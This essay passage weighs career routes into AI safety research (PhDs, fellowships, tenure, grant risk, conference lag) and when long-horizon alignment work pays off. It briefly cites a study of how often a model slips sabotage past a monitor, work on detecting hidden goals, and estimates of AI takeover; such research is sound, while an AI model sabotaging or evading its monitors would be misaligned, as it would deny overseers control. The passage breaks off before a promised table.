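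One reader offered to bet that companies will train many more alignment researchers than universities, and thought that five years as a research engineer builds research skills at least as well as most PhDs do. Another, who joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, explores research directions there with advice from a manager and many colleagues, but warned others against generalising from an unusual case. Fellowships have also changed the choice for newcomers to alignment, because they now provide weekly mentoring on a large scale. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026. But the mentoring usually ends within months, and Gleave's argument depends on years of it.

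The harshest criticism came from a reader of the essay, who claimed that many PhDs do harm. They teach poor methods and obscure writing, the reader argued, make people possessive about ideas, and sometimes reward fraud, so almost any other job is better preparation unless the adviser is honest and does good research. Gleave agreed that such labs exist and that students should avoid them, but not that everything depends on the adviser. He said that even a mediocre programme drills students in habits he often finds missing in the AI safety work of people without a PhD or close mentoring, such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating a training run with different random seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. He has seen plenty of students with flawed advisers become fine researchers, though he admits that universities may have selected people who would have done well anyway, a problem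 that also affects the fellowship figures.

He concedes that the PhD looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but says that if it takes ten, a student would still have about five years to contribute as a research lead. A reader objected that "within ten years" often means a 50% chance by then, so transformative AI could come in one year or nine, and people should start research as soon as possible.

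The ambiguity is real, but it doesn't count against the PhD in the way this reader thought. If transformative AI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, five years of training would use up half the time, and the later work would have to be twice as good to compensate. Suppose instead that the chance is the same every year and reaches even odds after ten. There is then a 71% chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived after five years, and if it hasn't, she can expect as much time ahead of her as she had at the start. So her later work has to be only 1.4 times as good. Another reader thought a PhD might plausibly improve someone's research threefold, which would be enough in both cases. (The comparison counts work during the PhD as worth nothing and gives early work no extra leverage.)

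### A PhD as a research job

The doctoral years usually have some value, because students spend most of their time on research. A student whose thesis is about AI safety may produce useful work throughout. If she does half as much good each year as she would have done in a job, she gives up the equivalent of two and a half years of work over a five-year PhD, whereas a student with an unrelated thesis gives up nearly all five.

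A PhD also provides funding, which many newcomers struggle to find. A reader of *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* called it the easiest source of research funding for anyone without a doctorate. The critic partly agrees, because middle- and high-ranking programmes are often easier to get into than safety organisations. A safety organisation that loses one candidate will hire another who cares about safety, but a PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in it. Few employers would give a 23-year-old time to try two or more ambitious agendas, but Gleave thinks a PhD student with a hands-off adviser has enough time to do so.

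University researchers have little computing power and often can't examine the inner workings of the most advanced models. They can show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a larger budget has to be interested enough to try it at scale. One former student thinks that most academic papers lead to nothing, partly because people outside the AI companies don't hear which problems are urgent. These limits matter most for near-term work. Theory, benchmarks and much of interpretability need less computing power, and a basic result can be useful even if no company adopts it soon.

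A PhD student can leave before finishing, though critics also object that the degree commits her for three to seven years, depending on the country. Lawsen remarks that dropping out is easier than dropping in, which is true of the procedure. To get in, she has to find a supervisor, collect references and compete for a place, often in an annual round, but she can leave whenever she decides to. She keeps her skills and publications, and an unfinished PhD needn't count heavily against her, since many employers in AI safety care more about work than degrees.

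Leaving can be much harder psychologically. The critic knows students who ought to quit but don't, because quitting feels like failing or letting people down. Before starting, this student had committed to reviewing the decision later, and by the time of the review was unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced that the research mattered. Without the review, it would have been easy to stay. Many doctoral students have poor mental health, which is bad in itself and lowers their output. Gleave and colleagues suspect, though, that the mental health of independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits may be no better. A student who counts on being able to leave should therefore set a review date before she enrols and decide what would make her go.

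### Todd's advice on influence

Influence takes longest to build, and it was central to the advice that Benjamin Todd gave when Qureshi (2026) interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 7 May 2026. He described three scenarios:

- People at the frontier companies are right. They automate AI research within a couple of years, and AI that can do almost any job on a computer follows between 2028 and 2030.
- The same thing happens more slowly, because of bottlenecks and perhaps slower growth in computing power, and automated AI research arrives in the early 2030s.
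- The current approach runs out and more computing power becomes too expensive, so progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

Some people think everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it, so help would matter most, and anyone who turned out to be wrong could usually change course. Todd's counterexample is a student who has just started college and might not have graduated by 2029. He thought someone who had worked her way up in government for ten years could help "maybe like 10 times, 100 times more" than a fresh graduate, so it may be worth the student gambling on having enough time to reach such a position. Averaging the two views, Todd concluded that people should plan for a date slightly later than the fastest scenario. Younger people should lean towards the medium-term scenario, while established people, who have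 less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on the fastest.

He described the best year to aim for as the one when a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of the work. Taken literally, that crossing point depends on the units used to measure each, so a person should instead look for the year when her ability times the probability-weighted leverage is highest. An ability that grows tenfold in ten years grows by about 26% a year, so aiming a year later is worthwhile if the weighted leverage falls by less than about 21% a year. For a hundredfold increase, the limit is about 37%. An established official whose influence grows by 5% a year should aim for the earliest date when she can do anything, unless leverage is falling very slowly.

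Todd's multiples were off-the-cuff guesses about government, and a researcher's influence may grow less steeply. His other evidence is that many people who moved into AI in about 2016, when 80,000 Hours first suggested it was a good time to do so, now hold senior positions in non-profits, safety teams and governments. That fits a horizon of about ten years, but he was recalling the people who succeeded, and they entered a small field with senior positions available.

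He also thinks people can change fields quickly, and has seen many do it in months by reading about the field, talking to people in it, and applying for jobs and for fellowships lasting three months to two years. Those who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere and then try again. For someone with ten years' experience in law or security, the first useful result and the peak of influence might be close together, whereas a student who follows the same advice will reach the first result sooner but not the peak.

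### A programmer with two offers

A 22-year-old who programs very well wants to lead alignment research one day. In late 2026 she has offers for both a five-year PhD with a supervisor who works on AI safety and a four-month fellowship, like Anthropic's, that starts in January 2027. The fellowship mainly requires strong Python skills, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

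If the PhD starts in the autumn, she can do both. The choice is difficult only if the PhD also starts in January, and then she should first ask the university to hold her place for a year. Ord's distribution puts about 4% on each year from 2032 to 2038, so finishing a year later lowers her chance of finishing in time from 80% to about 76%. In return, she would probably get a paper and might get a job. According to Gleave and colleagues, people often learn engineering faster in a company, and a student who starts a PhD later but more independently may be able to skip the stage of assisting older students. These benefits seem to justify giving up a twentieth of the value of her later career.

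Suppose the university refuses. Call the PhD route 100 if she starts now. If she takes the fellowship, she might be offered a job afterwards, and Anthropic's record gives a starting point, since over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company full-time. Otherwise she would apply for a new PhD place for autumn 2028, and the delay would reduce its value to about 91. If she has a 70% chance of finding a place as good as this one, and her fallback is worth 50, then failing to get a job leaves her with an average of 79. At a 35% chance of a job, the fellowship comes out ahead only if the job is worth more than 140, or 1.4 times the PhD. (The fallback and the 70% are invented, and the sum leaves out whatever she would produce before autumn 2028.)

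Her choice depends heavily on her view of timelines. On Ord's distribution, a job could be 1.4 times as valuable as a good PhD, but that would be a strong claim for someone who wants to lead research, especially since Anthropic's mentors pitch the projects and fellows help to shape them, which gives less practice in coming up with ideas. If she accepts the November view of Lifland and colleagues, most of the PhD's value would come too late, and a job that let her contribute in 2027 could easily be worth several times as much. If the PhD supervisor had no interest in safety and rarely met his students, she should lower the 100 considerably, and the fellowship would be the better choice on either forecast.

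If she turned down the fellowship, it would probably go to another strong applicant who cares about safety, so much of the work would get done without her, although she would lose the training. Given the broad view of timelines and this supervisor, she should take the PhD if it can't wait, start a safety project in her first year, and set a date about eighteen months in to review the decision.

If she manages to take the fellowship first, the later drop in income becomes a practical risk. Built In lists the fellowship's pay as $3,850 a week. Gleave warns that moving from an industry salary to a doctoral stipend feels like a massive pay cut even to people with savings, and advises anyone planning to return to university to keep to a strict budget in the meantime.

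## What academic jobs reward

The proposal gives academics more of the long-timeline bets, partly because universities have no product deadlines. A professor can in principle spend ten years on a theory of agents, but in practice this depends on what kind of job she has and how her employer and funders judge her. A postdoc whose contract ends in eighteen months may have less time to spare than an engineer at a frontier company.

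### The tenure clock

In the United States, a new assistant professor typically has six or seven years to build a record. The university then either gives her tenure, which is a job for life, or lets her go. Economists call this an up-or-out contract, and academics call the years before the decision the tenure track.

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes several ways the contract could affect her research. Before the tenure decision, she has good reason to pick projects that she can finish and publish in time. Afterwards, she won't lose her job if a project fails, so she can take more risks, but she could also stop trying. And because tenure is hard to get, the people who get it may be the kind who work hard under any contract.

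Tenure also comes late. In the sample that Tripodi and colleagues studied, 85% of professors got tenure between 6 and 14 years after their doctorates. A student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032, so she would probably get tenure between 2038 and 2046, if she gets it at all. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. If today's students are to make long-timeline bets, most of them will have to start before they have the job security that is supposed to make such bets possible.

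### What changes after tenure

The team started with a roster of about 314,000 professors at American universities that award PhDs. They selected those whose title changed from assistant to associate professor between 2012 and 2015, which usually marks tenure, and matched them with their publications from the five years before and after the change. After removing the humanities, particle physics and people with incomplete records, they had 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines.

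| | How the team measured it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Papers per year | Rose steeply before tenure, peaked the year before it, then stayed near the peak on average |
| Impact | "Hit" papers, meaning the top 5% by citations among papers from the same year and subfield | Hits generally fell after tenure, both in number and as a share of papers |
| Novelty | Papers whose reference lists combine journals that rarely appear together | The share of novel papers tended to rise |

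The change in output closely tracks the date of tenure. It appears whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorates, so age alone can't explain it, and it appears at universities of every rank. Professors' publication rates also converge as the decision approaches, differ least in the year before tenure, and then diverge again, which is what a shared deadline would produce. Only a tiny fraction of professors published nothing in the five years after tenure, and many more doubled their output.

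The fall in hits after tenure is harder to interpret. Tripodi and colleagues think it fits the view that an up-or-out contract brings out people's best work while the pressure lasts. But universities grant tenure partly on the basis of earlier papers, some of which will have done well by luck. People chosen after an unusually good run will do less well later, on average, even if their ability, effort and choice of projects stay the same. The sample also leaves out anyone who took risks before tenure, failed and had to leave, so it makes research on the tenure track look more successful than it was.

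The rise in novelty is small. When the team compared each professor's papers before and after tenure, allowing for subfield, a paper was about 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel afterwards. That is one extra novel paper in every 63, which would take a professor around 20 years at the group's average of about three papers a year. Comparing papers within the same journal cuts the difference to 0.7 points, which suggests that part of the change is in where professors publish. Growing experience might also explain some of the rise, since novelty shows no obvious break at tenure. On these estimates, Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), published by the business school where several of the team work, overstates the rise when it describes professors as "much more likely" to do research that is new to science after tenure.

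About two-thirds of the professors studied took up at least one new topic within five years of tenure. About a third dropped one, but nearly all kept at least one old topic. Among the roughly 5,000 who started something new, papers on the new topics became hits more often than their later papers on the old ones. A tenured professor who moved into alignment theory would therefore be making a fairly common kind of change, and would probably keep working on some of her old topics.

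Computer science and mathematics are the two disciplines closest to alignment research. After tenure, output in computer science levels off near its peak and most professors publish more per year than they did before, while in mathematics output falls and most professors publish less. Tripodi and colleagues link the difference to how people organise research. A computer scientist typically runs a grant-funded group and writes papers with her students and postdocs, so the group keeps publishing. Mathematicians more often work alone or with one or two others. Both fields produce fewer hits after tenure, and Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* reports the same for all 15 disciplines studied.

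A mathematician who publishes less after tenure may be spending years on one hard problem, as the proposal hopes, or may just be doing less research. Five years is too short to tell which, because a ten-year programme would still be unfinished when the data end.

The study partly supports the proposal. Tenured professors do slightly more unusual work, and their work reaches the top of the citation rankings less often, which fits the idea that they take more risks. But none of these measures includes how long a project took, and unusual work can be faster than conventional work. For example, a paper that combines two distant literatures can take three months, while a conventional theorem can take six years.

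The team couldn't assign tenure at random, so they compared the professors with graduates of similar PhD programmes who hadn't got tenure, had moved to Europe or worked for the US government. Output in those groups changed smoothly, without the break. The tenure system therefore probably plays some part in the break, although the people who enter the tenure track may differ from the others to begin with.

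Citations are a weak measure of quality, as Tripodi told Kellogg Insight, and they may be weaker still for alignment research. A company can adopt a safety technique without citing anyone, and the relevant audience for a theory of agents may be only thirty people. The study didn't analyze alignment researchers separately, and its data end in 2020.

An average is also weak evidence about any particular person. According to a press release on Newswise, an earlier study by Samuel Way and colleagues found that only about a fifth of researchers follow the textbook career of a quick rise, an early peak and a long decline, while the rest had all sorts of trajectories. A student choosing a supervisor can look at what each professor has done since tenure, which is better evidence than the average for the discipline.

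### What makes scientists take risks

Job security is only one influence on how much risk a researcher takes. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, review studies that, in their reading, show four others also matter. They cite Tian and Wang (2014) on tolerance for failure, Lerner and Wulf (2007) on time horizons, Wu and colleagues (2019) on the make-up of teams, and Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) on the way financial rewards are set up.

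A tenured professor has a long horizon and an employer that tolerates failure, but her funders may not tolerate it. In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 78% said they would change their research programmes significantly if funding agencies' demands didn't constrain them. Some would pursue more ambitious programmes, and others would test hypotheses that their peers think unlikely to succeed.

In their own study, Azoulay and Greenblatt examine whether funders penalise risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of American biomedical research, mostly through grants that scientists can apply to renew after a few years. A panel of other scientists scores each application. Azoulay and Greenblatt look at which grants were renewed across 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. Because there is no agreed measure of risk, they use four signs of it, all taken from the papers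 that the earlier cycle produced.

| Sign of risk | What it looks like | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Later researchers cite the work but ignore what it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that the scientist hadn't used in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
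| Standing out | Combinations that nobody else with funding in the same area was using | 4.0 points lower |

The NIH renewed 45% of grants overall, so a gap of 11 percentage points is large. Even scientists who proposed a change of direction, won the grant and made the change were less likely to get a renewal. On most of the measures, the penalty was larger for people on their first major grant and for those within ten years of their training. It was smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although that estimate is imprecise because the group is small.

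Some penalty for risk might be sensible, since many risky projects are bad. But among the renewed grants, the riskier ones generally produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests the panels held risky work to too high a standard. The study can't establish cause. Some scientists never applied for renewal, and a wide spread of citations might reflect something other than risk-taking.

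Alignment researchers don't usually depend on the NIH, and some AI safety funders may judge risk differently, but the general point probably still applies because panels of peers allocate much of the money for academic research. Tenure protects a professor's job but doesn't pay for her group. A failed grant application slows her down if she needs a whiteboard and two collaborators, but it may end the project if she needs to train models and pay six students.

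Azoulay and Greenblatt also give a reason to be careful with the word "novel". In their data the NIH rewarded novelty by about as much as it penalised risk. Their example of the difference is the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly easy to test. A scientist can do something new without much chance of failing, and panels seem to like that. The novelty that Tripodi and colleagues found after tenure could be partly of this safe kind. (The two teams measured novelty differently, so this is only a possibility.)

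Scientists who are similarly cautious early in their careers also seem to be cited more later. *Cautious explorers generate more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023) measured how often scientists in physics, chemistry and biomedicine moved into new research areas, and how far they moved each time. Those who moved often in their first four years but stayed close to what they knew did best later. They received about 19% more citations per paper than those who moved rarely but far, and about 10% more than everyone else as a group.

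By this measure, a doctoral student who goes from testing image classifiers to testing monitors for coding agents is making the kind of move that is rewarded, while one who leaves machine learning for the mathematical foundations of agency is not. The study adjusts for earlier citations and many other differences, but it can't rule out that cautious explorers are better scientists. A bet on long timelines also needn't be a large change of topic for a student trained in the relevant mathematics.

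### How long a failure each job allows

The difference between academic jobs that matters most for the proposal is how long someone can go without results before she misses out on the next job.

| Position | Longest failure she could probably survive | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PhD student | 1–2 years, early in the degree | She needs a thesis and usually some papers by the end |
| Postdoc | 6–12 months | A short contract, with job applications due well before it ends |
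| Assistant professor | 2–3 years, if her other projects succeed | The tenure decision |
| Tenured professor | 10 years or more for work she does alone, perhaps 3–5 for work that needs a group | Grants, and the careers of her students and postdocs |

These are rough estimates from typical contracts, and except for the assistant professor, they assume that the project takes most of her research time. Splitting time helps a great deal. An assistant professor who spends a fifth of her time on a theory of agents for six years and gets nothing from it has lost about fourteen months of work, which she could survive.

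The postdoc is in the weakest position because she has finished her training, has no permanent job, and potential employers will look at her recent publications. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* covers life scientists who had worked at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Postdocs with one first-author paper from their time there were 3.2 times as likely to be found leading a research group as those with none, and those with two or more were 6.6 times as likely. Some of this difference must arise because better scientists publish more. Alignment also has more jobs outside universities. But a postdoc who wants a faculty position would be unwise to spend her whole contract on something that might produce no paper.

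A PhD student has more time to recover from a failed project than a postdoc does. If she spends the first eighteen months of a five-year degree on an ambitious idea that fails, she still has three and a half years to do something else. The best time for a student to try a long-timeline bet may therefore be at the start. Her supervisor's judgement matters most then, because that is when she is least able to judge whether the idea is any good.

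A tenured computer scientist can survive a decade of failed research, but the students who do much of the work can't. To run a ten-year programme, she has to divide it into projects that can each become a student's thesis, or do the riskiest parts herself around teaching and committee work. A mathematician without a research group to support may have more freedom than the head of a large, well-funded lab.

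"Academics" is too broad a category for dividing up alignment research. Risky long-term projects suit tenured academics who can do the research themselves and doctoral students early in their degrees. Postdocs and assistant professors can contribute to a long programme, but they need to work on parts that produce results along the way.

### Conference dates and model releases

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed annual deadlines. Two of the largest are NeurIPS and ICML. The dates below come from the NeurIPS call for papers and calendar and the official ICML 2026 and ICML 2027 pages, except for the date of the 2026 ICML decisions, which comes from AI Scholar's conference listing, *ICML 2026*.

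| Conference | Full papers due | Decisions | Wait | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 13 weeks | 6–12 July 2026 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 20 weeks | December 2026 |
| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 14 weeks | 31 July–6 August 2027 |

Imagine a university team that wants to know how often Claude Opus 4.6 can slip sabotage past a monitor. Anthropic released the model in February 2026, just too late for ICML, so the team runs its tests in the spring and submits to NeurIPS on 6 May. Reviews arrive on 22 July and the paper is accepted on 24 September. By then companies had released at least these newer models:

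- Muse Spark, on 8 April, according to Axios's *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026).
- Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic published a system card on 9 June.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested by the end of June.
- Claude Opus 5, which has a score dated 24 July in ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).
- Grok 4.6, on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026).
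- Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, which 9to5Mac also reported.
- GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September.
- Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

The last of these appeared two days before the decisions. If NeurIPS had rejected the paper and the team had resubmitted it to ICML, the team would get a decision in May 2027, about fifteen months after the model came out.

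Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it estimated that a model spends a median of about seven weeks at the top of the index. The wait for a NeurIPS decision is nearly three times as long, not counting the months of research before submission.

Real papers show a similar delay. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 publications and found that the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old at publication. The sample was hand-picked, so the figure may not hold for the whole literature.

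*Frontier Lag* (2026), a much larger study, found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models, mostly for applied uses. The median paper tested models that scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch's index than the best model available at the time of the evaluation. Epoch's September 2026 data insight shows the frontier rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about nine months of progress at that pace.

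Conference review didn't cause that gap, which already existed when the researchers ran their tests. Cost and the effort of moving a finished experiment to a new model may explain some of it. The estimate is also uncertain, because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of evaluation. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Either careful authors use newer models, or the estimated dates for the other papers exaggerate the gap. Many papers also leave out details that readers need. Only about a fifth of the full-text articles on reasoning models said whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

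Limited access to models also constrains academics. Anyone who can pay can send prompts to most frontier models and study the replies, which is enough to test a monitor, but other questions require more access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced that wider access would follow the first limited release within days, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so a university team can't use it to measure how dangerous the model is in that area. METR's researchers could assess progress at Anthropic because the company gave them access, which few academics are offered.

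### Durable research and quick papers

An academic who measures what the newest model can do competes with people who have better access to it and don't have to wait for reviewers. She has reason to choose work that stays true when the models change, such as a theorem about when an agent accepts correction. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* makes a similar distinction, and points out that a study can be 500 days old and still be the best account of what it measured. Old results become a problem when authors use them to support claims about what AI can do now.

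Conference deadlines encourage a PhD student to pursue results she can finish in months. In 2026, the NeurIPS submission deadline fell fourteen weeks after ICML's, and other conferences have deadlines throughout much of the rest of the year. NeurIPS and ICML alone give her about ten chances to submit over a five-year PhD. If her classmates submit papers at most of them, a project that will produce nothing until its fourth year looks reckless.

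This is a serious problem for the theory of agents, because the early work consists of finding the right definitions. A definition without a theorem is hard to publish, and one chosen because it gives an easy theorem may be wrong. Other long programmes are easier to divide into papers. Someone developing a general way to detect hidden goals in networks could publish a test on small models, then a failure of that test, then a better test.

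Academics can satisfy both pressures because research can be durable without being slow. A team might spend six months on a statistical method for estimating how many sabotage attempts a monitor misses, and the method would apply to Claude Opus 5.5 as well as to Opus 4.6. Such a project suits both a university and the conference calendar. This helps the proposal less than it might seem, because publication lag gives academics a good reason to do this kind of work but no particular reason to start something that takes ten years.

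The lag also matters less because machine learning researchers routinely post preprints, which are papers made public before reviewers have approved them. The team with the Opus 4.6 results could have posted them in May, and an engineer at Anthropic could have read them the same day. The wait until September would then have delayed the team's credit much more than anyone's use of the work. Preprints don't remove every delay, since the team still has to do the research and write it up, and the results may still be about an old model. But the argument that academics shouldn't do near-term work because publishing takes too long is mostly about their careers, rather than whether others could use the work in time.

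That problem still affects what people choose to study. A postdoc who started in September 2026 and will apply for faculty jobs a year later has four months to do research for the ICML deadline in January 2027, or eight months for NeurIPS in May if the calendar stays the same. She has to meet one of those deadlines to have an accepted paper from either conference on her CV when she applies. Her preprint may be useful to a safety team by the summer, and an employer in AI safety might hire her because of it, but a faculty hiring committee is more likely to wait for the acceptance.

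## Whether long-horizon research is worth doing now

One objection to long-horizon research is that everyone, from students to tenured professors, should do near-term work now. Even a tenured mathematician who could safely spend ten years on a theory of agents might do more good with near-term work, because the theory will come too late if transformative AI arrives soon, and she can start it later if transformative AI is further off.

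The objection only claims that work for dates after 2031 can wait, so it doesn't require short timelines to be likely. Someone who puts 80% of their probability on those later dates, as Ord does, can accept it.

### 500 people and two dates

A toy example from 2023 applies this reasoning to a planner with 500 people, the only ones who will ever work on making transformative AI safe. She thinks it is equally likely to arrive in 10 or 20 years, and she wants to put equal effort into preparing for each date.

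To give each date 5,000 person-years of work, she has to put all 500 people on the earlier date for the first ten years. If she instead assigns 250 to each and the earlier date passes without incident, all 500 will spend the second decade on the later date, which will then have had 7,500 person-years of work against 2,500 for the earlier one.

Equal totals are also the best choice if returns diminish in a standard way, with each doubling of effort adding the same amount of safety. If the planner spends x person-years on the earlier date, the later date gets 10,000 − x, so she maximises

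½ log(x) + ½ log(10,000 − x)

The maximum is at x = 5,000, which again means everyone.

The answer depends on the dates. If the two dates were 10 and 15 years away, there would be only 7,500 person-years in total, and 125 of the 500 people should start on the later date immediately. But if the field doubled in size after the first ten years, the planner would again put everyone on the earlier date. AI safety has been growing fast, which supports the objection.

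The formula treats a person-year spent on the later date as equally useful whether it comes in year 1 or year 19. The whole objection depends on this assumption. Suppose instead that preparing for the later date requires a theory that must be developed in sequential steps, taking twelve years in total. If 500 people start in year 10, they will finish in year 22, two years too late. If ten people are enough for the early steps, the planner could avoid this delay by having them start now, and the earlier date would lose only 2% of its effort.

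The planner also learns in year 10 that the earlier date has passed, an advantage real people lack. Suppose instead that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. A researcher who defers the theory for a year will then face the same odds, so she will have the same reason to defer again and will never start. A theory that takes ten years to develop has a 50% chance of being ready in time if she starts now and 25% if she starts in ten years.

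On Ord's distribution, a ten-year programme that starts in January 2027 has about a 59% chance of finishing before transformative AI. Starting two years later lowers that to 50% and reduces the programme's expected value by about 15%. A researcher could make up for this if two more years of knowledge made the research 17% better, or if her near-term work during the delay was worth more than the lost value.

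### Ord's reasons to act early or late

Whether work can wait depends on the kind of work. Ord examined this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) for every risk that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety might discover that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

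He also gave four reasons for acting early. The examples from alignment are new.

| Reason | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Course setting | The sooner a field leaves a wrong path, the less effort it wastes | Showing that a popular definition of "goal" can't apply to trained networks |
| Self-improvement | A lasting skill is useful in every later year | Completing a doctorate |
| Growth | Early work brings in people or money, which produce more work later | A professor trains five students, who go on to train their own |
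| Serial depth | Some steps must follow others, so extra people can't make up for a late start | Finding definitions before proving theorems |

Ord guessed that work on growth or on finding a better direction could be ten times as valuable if done early. An hour of early movement-building might lead to a hundred extra hours of work later.

Training and field-building are also most useful if timelines are long, but the objection to starting long-horizon work now clearly fails for them. A student who puts off her doctorate until she can rule out short timelines will have fewer years to use it. A professor who has trained nobody by 2035 can't catch up by taking on fifty students that year. These plans also depend less on predicting which problems will matter, because skilled people can turn to whatever problem proves important.

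The case for starting the theory itself is weaker. It depends on serial depth, the factor Ord was least sure about. The business examples he knew suggested that work needs a head start of a couple of years at most. A theory of agents might need far longer, because its definitions, theorems and tests on real networks have to come in that order. Several groups could shorten the search by trying rival definitions at once, but nobody knows how long the full sequence would take.

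In 2014, Ord advised building up people, money and understanding first, and leaving most research on specific risks for later decades. A survey of AI experts at the time gave a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, which was then more than 25 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, so by his reasoning the period for direct research is much closer. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because researchers can study AI agents that resemble the ones they are worried about.

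Not knowing what advanced AI will be like remains a serious problem for work aimed at the 2040s. A team can't build a monitor for a kind of AI that nobody has invented. A theory about any system with goals would still apply if the technology changed, but it may be too general to help with the systems that companies actually build. Many people in AI safety think most early alignment research won't prove useful, because researchers had to guess what advanced AI would be like.

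Ord allowed that some direct research has to come early, to find out whether a risk is credible or to win the academic respect that attracts more researchers. One reader of the copy crossposted from the Global Priorities Project went further, arguing that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only discuss research attract others who like discussing it. Researchers also learn things from trying a concrete problem that they can't learn from planning. Both are good reasons for a few people to work on long-horizon theory now, but neither would justify hundreds doing so.

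Another reader suggested that early researchers have more impact because they do a larger share of all the work. The reply was that someone who solves the easiest problems leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the total changes little unless early work causes more work to happen. For example, a good definition in the theory of agents could let other people start proving theorems with it.

### Which timelines offer more leverage

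Even if the theory can't wait, near-term work might be so much more valuable that it should still come first. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor examined this in a January 2026 research note for Forethought, comparing three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be ahead, governments will have barely adapted, and AI will probably improve very quickly afterwards. The safety community will have money that it has no time to spend. By 2035, society will have lived with capable AI for a decade, and China could be leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and safety researchers will understand the problem better but may have less influence on whoever is building the AI.

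MacAskill and Taylor then estimated how good the future would be in each case if AI doesn't take over. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that humanity has to pass four tests to reach one. Each probability in the table assumes that humanity has passed the tests listed above it. Taylor's estimate comes first and MacAskill's second.

| Test | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
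|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who have other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

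(Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but leaves 2035 the best of the three.)

Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by Taylor's estimates and 54% more by MacAskill's, hence Forethought's range of 30–50%. Both researchers think experienced people who can start immediately may still have more leverage in the 2027 case, because the field would then be short of skilled people rather than money. Longer timelines would give the field time to grow. The effective altruism community, which much of the safety field comes from, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. MacAskill and Taylor expect larger reductions in takeover risk on longer timelines partly because of this growth.

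Funders have more reason to plan for AI timelines closer to 2035 than for shorter ones. It's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, when there are few trained people to hire. A slower transition might also give funders longer to pay for human-level AI researchers that people can still control.

MacAskill and Taylor trust the numbers very little. They say they could easily have put the best future in the 2027 case if they had made the estimates on another day. In the table, the risk of a tiny group taking control accounts for a gap of only 5% or 8% between 2027 and 2035, and most of the rest comes from the last two tests. That may explain their doubt, since Taylor describes her numbers for both tests as guesses and MacAskill feels especially unsure about the last one.

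Their conclusion still weakens the objection. They think that work to prevent a takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away, and a student starting now would be a capable researcher before the end of that range.

An AI safety researcher who replied to Ord's essay on broad timelines disagreed. He thought most people should focus on short timelines, partly because if AI comes early, the risk is greater, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and useful projects are easier to choose because the world will have changed less. He added that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines seems less useful if AI comes early.

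A simple calculation shows when his last point matters a great deal. Suppose a near-term project is worth 1 if transformative AI arrives within five years and 0.5 if it arrives later, because half of the work carries over. Suppose also that the theory is worth nothing if transformative AI arrives within five years. The table shows how much the theory would have to be worth in the later case to be the better choice.

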